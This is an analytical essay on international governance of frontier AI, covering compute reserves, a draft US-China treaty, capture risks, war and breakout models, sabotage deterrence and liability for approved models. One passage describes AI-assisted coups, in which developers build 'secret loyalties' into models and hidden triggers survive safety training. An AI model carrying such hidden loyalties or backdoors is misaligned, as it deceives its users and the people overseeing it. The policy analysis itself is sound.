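Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", through which one or more governments would buy most of the newest AI chips and decide how many to release. They might, for example, review the evidence every six months and release only half of the chips buyers had ordered if AI seemed to be advancing too fast. Officials could also use this power to help a favoured company or withhold chips from a critic's business. Sastry and colleagues warn that the reserve might give too much power to its member states or to the individuals running it, and leave open whether anyone should have such power.

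Capture could begin with ordinary lobbying. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that leading countries or companies could use temporary influence over regulation to make their advantage permanent. A large company might support a licence that is too expensive for its smaller rivals. Even a sincere ban can shut out rivals. The draft treaty, for example, would protect OpenAI's existing models from new competitors of the same size.

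A body that owned AI models could also keep the best ones for itself. Sastry and colleagues see advantages in a shared laboratory, or "CERN for AI", but warn that it could greatly expand the power of international organisations. In the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government could gain a monopoly on the technology. They cite Adam Thierer, an American critic of technology regulation, on the mixed record of international efforts to regulate technology and the difficulty of writing rules that rival blocs would all obey.

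A badly designed transnational body could be both too weak and too strong. If the United States and China held vetoes, it might do nothing about the two largest AI powers while dictating terms to everyone else.

The economist Bryan Caplan takes the fear of abuse furthest. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year. He thought exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for creating such a government, and that uniting against a threat might be more dangerous than the threat.

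In an earlier post for Econlib (2005), Caplan explained how competition between states limits tyranny. A totalitarian system lasts only if each leader's successor still believes in it. But a state with freer rivals falls behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from the outside world, and what they learn can destroy their belief in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. A body that could stop all competing AI projects would remove some of the same pressure, and loyal AI systems might make it easier to pass power to a successor.

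Caplan admitted that his estimate involved guesswork and said that anyone who feared for the future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously. His comparison also depends on his view in 2008 that AI was probably no more dangerous to him than air travel. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, as Scher and colleagues do for the sake of argument, could agree with everything Caplan wrote about tyranny and still support an international body. If such a body cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points and raised the risk of lasting tyranny by one, it would be worth having unless tyranny were more than twice as bad as extinction.

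A global AI regulator would lack most of a world government's powers, such as raising taxes or commanding an army, but one objection to world government would still apply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points out that people could not escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad. A worldwide ban on a research project would likewise prevent scientists from taking it to another country, as they can try to do today when one country prohibits it.

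### Coups with the help of AI

A coup usually needs many people, and some of them may refuse to take part. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that AI could remove this limit by doing the work of those who refuse. A head of state might have government AI systems trained to obey one person instead of the law, and later use them to cancel an election.

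The plotters could also be people inside a private company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) presents a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually use it to gain power. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how developers might build in "secret loyalties", so that a model appears to serve everyone but works for one person. Nobody has carried out a coup this way, but Anthropic has shown that a model can behave normally until a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, and that standard safety training may not remove the trigger.

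An international body would face this danger mainly if it had advanced models of its own. A director who ran the world's only frontier project could give its models secret loyalties, and no rival laboratory would have equally capable models to look for them. A licensing body would have much less worth stealing. Under the draft treaty, the technical body could demand copies of the models that companies trained with its approval, but these would normally be weaker than models already on sale. Its records of everyone's chips might be more useful to plotters.

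Governments have long tried to prevent coups by dividing their armed forces so that no commander controls all of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing control over computers helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering from a takeover. Suppose a director seized a joint project. The host country's government could cut the power, help the chip supplier switch off the chips, or send police to enforce a court order. All three safeguards would fail if the host refused to act. If other members held digital keys that the chips needed to keep running, the project would have a safeguard that did not depend on the host.

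The draft treaty has a similar weakness. Removing the head of the technical body, ordering a surprise inspection and declaring a violation all require the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could block any of them.

### Whether power is already too concentrated

Supporters of external control can reply that a few companies and two states already have too much power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but severe scenario in which AI companies buy up large parts of the economy and merge with the security services of the United States and China. They could then punish a whole country by denying it essential software. Foreign customers experienced a milder version of this in June 2026, when US government action took two leading models offline. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, which does not require a transnational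 body.

The reply is stronger for states than for companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the compute in use at the five developers with the most compute, so it had rivals that could examine its claims and sell alternatives. But all five are American, so one government can give orders to all of them. External control could reduce or increase that government's power, depending on the design.

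| Arrangement | Who could stop a project | Who would have the best models | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | The company or its home government | Several rival companies | An executive or head of state uses them to take power |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The United States or China, for any training run above 10^22 FLOP | Owners of existing models | The two powers hold back everyone else |
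| Certification of national regulators | Those regulators | Licensed companies and exempt military projects | Large markets shut out competitors |
| MAGIC, the proposed worldwide monopoly | The consortium | The consortium | Whoever controls it faces no rival |

The draft treaty would reduce companies' power by banning their largest training runs, but it would give the United States and China more power over other countries. Scher and colleagues can fairly answer that nobody could seize a superintelligence if none existed. That answer no longer applies to MAGIC once it starts building more advanced models.

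Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project led by democracies but lists concentration of power among the main risks. If AI keeps increasing the leaders' advantage, private power could also become much more concentrated than it is now. The current distribution of power is therefore a weak argument for either side.

### Narrow powers and independent courts

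Sastry and colleagues would limit a regulator to large-scale AI computing. AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the regulator could leave almost every computer alone. They also recommend restricting the information officials can demand and reviewing the rules at least once a year. In future, a chip might report only whether its owner had followed the rules.

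Those limits would weaken as algorithms improved and the regulator had to lower its compute threshold and supervise more people. Requiring a new vote of the members before each reduction would slow this expansion, but it would also give violators more time.

A ban on a specific use, such as designing biological weapons, would be easier to keep within limits than a ban on general progress. Officials would have less excuse to interfere with a company that made translation software. But they might still need to test the company's models, because a general-purpose model can have abilities its developer never intended.

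Courts can stop officials from exceeding their powers, as the Coal and Steel Community's court did when it overruled the High Authority on prices. The draft treaty names no court, and the Executive Council would judge disputes itself, including those about its own members. An independent court would also need protection from vetoes. Members of the World Trade Organization choose its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until too few remained to hear a case. The WTO has been unable to decide appeals since December 2019.

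### Expiry dates and the right to leave

An expiry date limits how long a captured body can do harm. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement capping training compute should end, assuming that China and all NATO members had joined. None of the comparable treaties Finke surveyed specifies when its purpose would be complete. They mostly set out what happens when an unhappy member wants to leave.

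Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four standards. The first is accuracy, which means the condition reflects whether AI has become safer, even if companies try to manipulate the result. The second is verifiability, which means everyone can see when the members have met the condition. The other two are how much freedom states keep and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent.

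| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, judged by each state | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

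Some of these conditions could shift power. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an AI incident. If the limits ended only after a global project had started, and the treaty required a certain country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out. Finke also warns that the project could become powerful compared with any one of its members, so governments might never agree to create it.

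Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The member states would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This would let members respond if an outsider suddenly started to catch up.

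Finke's plan and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues have opposite defaults. Under Finke's plan, the limits end if governments cannot agree, so a government that wanted to race could wait for the deadline, and companies could prepare for it. Under the draft treaty, which has no expiry date, the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to change them. People have reason to prefer Finke's default if they mainly fear a permanent tyranny, and the treaty's if they mainly fear extinction.

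If efficiency grew sixfold a year, a training run just under a fixed compute limit after five years could match one that would have needed about 7,800 times as much compute at the start. Even a five-year agreement would therefore need to lower its limit regularly, or most of its effect would disappear before it expired.

Members could give different rules different lifetimes. The ban on large training runs might expire after five years while the register of chips continued, so that governments could restore the ban quickly. Members could also let a broad majority renew the ban, which would prevent any one country from ending it alone. But the United States and China would probably insist on vetoes over renewal as well.

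The right to leave protects members from a body that has gone wrong, but it also makes breakout easier. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although many governments never accepted its withdrawal as valid, it tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

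The draft treaty would require a departing country to give up its large chip clusters, to prevent a similar breakout. A small country might have to comply, but nobody could easily make the United States surrender most of the world's AI compute. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or move important equipment to third countries. The switches would need their own voting rule. A government that could use them alone could threaten every business and hospital that depended on the other's data centres, but requiring both governments to agree would let the departing one block their use.

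## How a shift of control could lead to conflict between states

A switch that can disable another country's data centres changes the balance of power between the two governments, as any large transfer of control over AI would. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight over disputes even though war destroys things both sides could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which also threatens Bostrom's plan for open global investment.

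### Fighting before control shifts

Suppose countries A and B divide benefits worth 100 in each of four periods. Either can start a war, which reduces each side's total benefits by 10 and gives the winner all the benefits in the remaining periods. If war starts today, A has a 50% chance of winning. After the first period, a body that B dominates will take control of advanced AI, and A's chance will fall to 10%.

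If A fights now, it can expect half of the 400 at stake, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting, or 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190. If it waits, only 300 will be at stake and a war will be worth 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 to A, so B will have no reason to offer more than 20. Even if B gave A all of the first period's 100, peace would be worth at most 100 + 20 = 120 to A, so A fights.

War is worth 190 to each country, less than the 200 each would get from an even split of the 400. B might sincerely offer that split, but nothing would make B keep its word once A's chance of winning had fallen to 10%.

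If A's chance of winning fell only to 40%, a later war would be worth 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 to A, and B would have to offer at least that much. Peace could be worth up to 100 + 110 = 210 to A, and A would accept any deal that gave it at least 80 of the first 100. In this example, a bargain exists as long as A's chance of winning in the second period is at least one in three.

A gradual loss of power need not lead to war, even if A loses as much as in the first case. In the next table, A's chance still ends at 10%. The last column adds everything B could give A in the current period to what A could get by fighting in the next.

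| Period | A's chance of winning | Value of war to A | Most that peace could be worth to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 190 | 210 |
| 2 | 40% | 110 | 140 |
| 3 | 25% | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 100 |

Both sides can do better from peace than from war in every period, because B can always compensate A for the next step. Governments could likewise introduce chip registers, inspections and training limits one at a time, with each side gaining something at every stage. Scher and colleagues sketch such a sequence in an appendix to their draft treaty. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. Later the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. A sudden jump in AI capability could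 still make one of the steps too large to compensate for.

Unlike the states in the example, real governments do not know their chances of winning, and Fearon's other main explanation for war is that they have reasons to mislead each other about those chances. The example also assumes that war settles the dispute for good, which it seldom does. The assumed loss of 10 from fighting is far too low for nuclear powers. If each side lost 100 by fighting, A would gain nothing from war even when its chance of winning was about to fall to 10%, and in a nuclear war both sides could lose more than the whole 400. The commitment problem therefore explains sabotage, blockades or attacks on weaker countries better than it explains a deliberate nuclear war.

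### Fear of losing a lead

The United States would lose the most from training limits because it is ahead. An American government that accepted them would worry that China might continue in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, assumes a longer time. It models a follower that initially makes about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader. That source of progress shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

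China would have more to fear from a joint project that left it out. Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style consortium would deliberately give its members a long lead, which is the kind of shift that makes A fight in the example. The members' good intentions might not reassure China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival's superintelligence project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. They expect China would not wait quietly for a large American government project to finish.

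Negotiations could also speed up the AI race for a while. An agreement that freezes each country's position rewards whoever is ahead on the day it starts. France and China both carried out nuclear tests in 1995 and 1996, shortly before they signed a treaty banning such tests. AI companies that expected a limit on training could likewise hurry to finish their largest models before it took effect.

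### Inspection that looks like spying

Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For AI, inspectors would need a register of chips, which a rival government could use to locate every large data centre in the country and bomb or hack it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site after the Executive Council approved the visit. Until the inspectors entered, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Both the accused and accusing countries would have to approve the inspectors, which should keep out the most obvious spies. The treaty would also allow less intrusive monitoring of military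 and intelligence data centres, but Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might think this unfair.

States have some reason to suspect inspectors of spying. In January 1999, US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked on the United Nations teams looking for Iraq's banned weapons. Even ordinary talks can serve intelligence purposes. Former US officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That prospect may help persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say less in the talks.

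Like Scher, Hendrycks and his co-authors would leave some inspections to an AI system so that people see fewer trade and military secrets. Rival governments would suspect each other of trying to tamper with the system.

### Disputed findings

In the draft treaty, a government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines so that governments would be willing to wait for a ruling before acting alone.

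One definition in the draft would require members to assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, which could turn a technical dispute into a security crisis. Suppose a Korean company trained a translation model and slightly exceeded the limit because its engineers miscounted the compute. Korea could not defend itself by pointing out that the model only translated. It would have to convince the Council that no violation had occurred, or that the violation did not justify a severe response.

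The draft would also let a single member use force before the Council had agreed on anything, provided the member had "credible evidence" and considered the action necessary and proportionate. The Council would review the action afterwards. The United States or China could therefore veto a formal finding but could not stop the other from attacking, and the attacker could use its own veto to avoid punishment if the review went against it.

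### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the board of the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States joined in nine days later, and its targets included the enrichment plant Iran had built under a mountain at Fordow. Scher and colleagues cite these strikes as a precedent for using force to stop a dangerous technology.

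The IAEA's finding may have affected the date of Israel's attack or made the attack easier to justify, but the timing does not show that it caused the attack. Israel could not have prepared such a large operation overnight, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered the preparations in November 2024 and originally planned to strike in April 2025. A 60-day deadline that President Trump had set for a nuclear deal had also just passed.

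The case shows that a finding by an international body does not always lead to a joint response. The board had not yet referred Iran to the UN Security Council, and Israel and the United States acted without the Council's authority. A finding gives every government the same official evidence, and a government that already wants to attack can use it to justify doing so.

The strikes also made inspection harder. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer confirm what had happened to more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. An attack on an AI project could have a similar result. Bombs would destroy the chips in a data centre, but copies of the model could survive elsewhere, and the country would have little reason to let inspectors look for them.

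### Breakout

A breakout is an attempt to gain a decisive lead by leaving an agreement or secretly breaking it. Its chance of success depends on how quickly the others notice and how long they need to respond. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their AI chips, which makes a breakout faster. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to be good enough to make this destruction unnecessary.

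In a paper published in November 2026, Gan tries to calculate how long a pause could last. In this scenario, two countries agree to stop improving their best models, and each can then comply or secretly continue. If both comply, each receives a payoff of 2.5, minus the cost of monitoring. A country that cheats without being caught in time receives 3.2. If the other country catches it in time, both return to an open race and receive 1.0 each.

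Cheating is worth 3.2 to a country if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught, so with a chance q of getting caught it is worth 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q on average. This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when q is about 32%. Inspectors therefore need to catch roughly one cheat in three to make compliance worthwhile, and they must do so before the cheating country overtakes the other. Monitoring costs more when they have less time, because they have to find violations faster.

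Stockpiles of chips keep growing during Gan's pause, even though the models do not improve, so a country that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. The table shows the results for the country that is six months behind.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from complying after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
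| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Gan then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
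| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart its own project | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | The agreement never holds |

The last row is discouraging for an agreement between near equals, though American companies currently have far more compute than Chinese ones. Even the best of these results falls well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

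Gan stresses that the payoffs are invented and that no evidence supports particular values, so the dates are illustrations. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader overtaken by a cheat would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced stage first, so the dates matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

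Another result is that a very dangerous race gives countries a strong reason to make an agreement but weakens the threat to restart the race, which is needed to enforce it. If an open race carried the 80% risk of catastrophe that Gan's scenario gives it, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even after catching another country cheating. Nothing would then deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. The agreement would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

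Members could adopt a cap on chip production like the one in the draft treaty. In Gan's model, the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking if chip stocks stopped growing. But the cap would also have to cover chips made in secret, and better algorithms could still shorten that time.

### Force against holdouts

A holdout is a state or firm that stays outside an agreement and so isn't bound by it. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up with today's frontier. They therefore want every country to join, and expect most will in return for security and access to AI. Countries that refused could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

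If these measures failed, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could use force against other members, countries that had refused to join and countries that had left the agreement.

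Under the draft, the attacker would have to name its targets publicly, say what would make it stop, and stop once that happened. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to treat a permitted attack as aggression and not to retaliate.

A country that refused to join would have made no such promise, and treaties do not normally bind non-members. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the danger could justify acting before an attack. Most governments have been reluctant to accept that argument for threats that are not imminent, partly because any country could use it against a rival.

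Force would also work better against some states than others. If a small country without nuclear weapons built a forbidden data centre, the United States and China together could almost certainly destroy it. If India did not join, they would have to threaten a nuclear power with more than a billion people. An attack on a data centre in the territory of an American or Chinese ally could lead to war between the United States and China. Economic pressure would be much safer, and it could work as long as only a few companies make advanced chips.

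Scher and colleagues write the threat of force into the treaty because they think a clear threat is less likely to need carrying out. This reasoning is plausible if a government believes the threat and thinks superintelligence is dangerous. But a government that doesn't believe either might see the treaty as an attempt by two powers to keep the technology from everyone else.

### Deterrence by sabotage

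Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another with threats, without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, a state that tried to gain a monopoly on power through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

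The rivals would start with espionage, such as hacking the phones of a company's researchers. They could then secretly damage training runs or make chips fail more often. After that they could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres above ground cannot be protected from hypersonic missiles and building them underground would take three to five times as long.

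They still want governments to make the standoff safer. Each side should know in advance which actions would provoke which responses. Companies should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Governments should let rivals see enough to tell a bid for superintelligence from a chatbot service, and could install switches that let several states shut down a project together.

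Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses because armed forces want many of the abilities that a pause would prevent. They write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly answers this objection because it provides for both inspections and force. The two proposals involve many of the same weapons, but the treaty would define violations beforehand and give the accused country a chance to explain.

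Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rivals would have to notice a dangerous project and disable it before it could produce a decisive advantage. Companies would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Both conditions may hold while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they could fail if it needed fewer.

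Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine the United States and China going to war over apparently harmless research. The sceptical works they cite include *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. This helps a saboteur avoid retaliation, but sabotage will not deter a government that does not know it was attacked. A government could also blame a rival for a failure that its own engineers caused.

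### The danger of war without control

These dangers justify rejecting external control only if they are worse than the dangers of continuing without it. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described several ways an uncontrolled race could also lead to war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Leaders who thought their country was falling behind might hand some decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system known as the "dead hand".

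A race could also make both sides overconfident, because AI is so hard to measure that each might believe it would win. One side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Leaders who thought, even wrongly, that AI could soon find every nuclear submarine or stop every missile might be tempted to strike early in a crisis. Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, because countries could develop countermeasures.

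Rendall and colleagues also consider a preventive war, in which a country attacks to stop a rival from becoming too strong. They think this is unlikely as long as leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. The danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race to superintelligence would also make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more dangerous. They see little sign that China is racing now, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

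Barnett and Scher, both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rated the risks of four possible futures in May 2025.

| Scenario | War | Loss of control over AI | Permanent bad government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated worldwide halt | Low | Low | Medium |
| Light regulation of private companies | Medium | High | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | High | High |
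| Mutual threats of sabotage | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and MIRI has long favoured a halt. Its "low" rating for war is also for a halt that countries have agreed to and can verify. A halt that two powers imposed on unwilling countries would be closer to the sabotage scenario, where Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

Much of the risk of conflict, with or without external control, depends on whether governments believe AI can give anyone a decisive advantage. If they doubt it, they have little reason to go to war over a rival's project or to accept a strict treaty. If they become convinced of it, a race becomes much more dangerous, and so does every suspected violation of an agreement. A strict treaty would then probably be safer than a race if the United States and China had both joined willingly. If either had stayed out, trying to enforce the treaty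 against it could be more dangerous than a race. Modest agreements to report accidents or share safety research carry very little risk of war, whatever governments believe.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have so far taken modest steps. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow. Their teams discussed AI again shortly before the September summit in Washington, as part of trade consultations (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

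ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on the dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in Washington. The statements are almost identical, and neither mentions training limits, inspections or penalties. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating better during them, though Wu reported that the Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

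In late October, officials were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI an outcome of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November (The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026)). All of these reports predate that meeting and the November dialogue, so they do not cover the results of either.

The September agreements match the early stages of the sequence that Scher and colleagues outline, in which officials set up secure channels well before any limit on training. They also fit the lesson of the commitment problem, since neither country gave up so much power that it would regret doing so if the other stopped cooperating.

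Small steps are also easy to reverse. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The new AI dialogue developed alongside negotiations on tariffs and rare earths, and the trade truce that the leaders extended in September was to last only two more months. Either government could stop answering the AI channel to pressure the other over a different issue, perhaps during the crisis when they most needed the channel.

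## Conflict between governments and companies over responsibility

Governments can also come into conflict with AI companies, including those in their own countries, over who should make decisions and who should answer for the results. Today OpenAI decides whether to release a model and may have to defend that decision in court. If a transnational body had to approve the release first, the company could say it had followed the rules, while the body and its members could each blame somebody else.

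### When an approved model causes harm

Suppose a transnational body licenses a new model from an American company. Three months later, an agent running on the model breaks into the computers of several Kenyan hospitals and shuts them down, and patients die.

The patients' families could sue the company in Kenya or the United States. The law behind the licence would determine whether it protected the company. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a heart catheter prevented an injured patient from suing its maker under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost part of her arm sue the maker of an approved drug. Congress had restricted such lawsuits for devices but not for drugs.

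The European Union's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove negligence, but a company can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. An order to remove a safeguard might count as such a requirement, but a licence that only permits a release probably would not.

A company would have less reason to be careful if its licence gave it a complete defence. If it found a serious flaw after approval, it might gain by keeping quiet. The founders of the body could avoid much of this by limiting the defence to risks the company had disclosed. But officials who had read the disclosure and approved the model anyway would then look responsible themselves.

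The families would find it harder to sue the US government for poor supervision. American law lets people claim compensation for the negligence of federal employees, but not for injuries suffered abroad or for most decisions that involve policy judgement. A Kenyan court would probably grant the United States immunity, because supervising an industry is an act of government.

Kenya could bring a claim of its own. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farms in Washington State. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Kenya would normally need American consent for a court to hear its case.

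A transnational body that approved an AI model may be hard to hold responsible, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts, partly so that no member can control them through its own judges. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in India on condition that it met environmental standards. Local farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington, saying that the plant had polluted their water and destroyed their livelihoods.

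In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the IFC had only the immunity of a foreign government, which does not cover commercial activity in the United States. The villagers still lost, because lower courts decided that their case was mainly about events in India. An AI body would be harder to sue than the IFC, since issuing licences is not a commercial activity. Its founders could also give it almost complete immunity, like that of the United Nations.

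UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. A treaty requires the UN to provide a way to settle private claims against it out of court, but the UN told the victims that theirs were "not receivable". An American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. The UN apologised later that year and announced a $400 million plan to help, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

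The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on the responsibility of international organisations in 2011. The articles are not a treaty and do not give victims a court. Under them, an organisation is responsible if it breaks one of its own international obligations. Kenya would therefore have to show that the body had broken an obligation, for example because officials had skipped a test the treaty required. It would not be enough to show that the body had approved a model that later caused harm.

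Member states can be responsible if they accepted responsibility or led the victim to rely on them, but membership in the organisation alone does not make them responsible. A state also cannot avoid an obligation by having the organisation do something the state could not lawfully do itself.

| Whom the families might pursue | How | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The company | A lawsuit in Kenya or the United States | The licence, bankruptcy, or difficulty in tracing the attack to the model |
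| The United States | An American lawsuit, or a claim by Kenya | The exclusion of injuries abroad; no court without US consent |
| The transnational body | A national court, or a claims process if the founders create one | Immunity, or proof that officials followed the rules |
| Other member states | A claim by Kenya | Membership alone does not make them responsible |

The families could lose every one of these claims even if everyone agreed that the model had caused the deaths. In 2011, an international tribunal recognised a similar gap in the rules for seabed mining. A mining company must pay for damage from its wrongful acts, but the state that sponsors it is liable only if the state failed to supervise the company properly. If the state supervised the company properly and the company ran out of money, some damage could go uncompensated, so the tribunal suggested a trust fund to cover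 it.

Another solution is to follow nuclear law. Several treaties make the operator of a nuclear power station liable without proof of fault, usually up to a limit, and require it to carry insurance. An AI treaty could do the same and add a fund for larger losses. If companies paid 0.1% of the nearly $1 trillion a year they spend on AI infrastructure, the fund would receive about $1 billion a year. That would cover the damage from many hospital break-ins but not from a worldwide disaster.

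### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government and American AI companies have argued for much of 2026 about who controls frontier models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

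In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and that three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also bars contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

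The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing tasks the contract allowed. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for refusing a demand. The dispute stemmed from a disagreement about responsibility. The Pentagon wanted the law alone to limit how it used the model, while Anthropic did not think it should supply the technology for a use just because that use was lawful.

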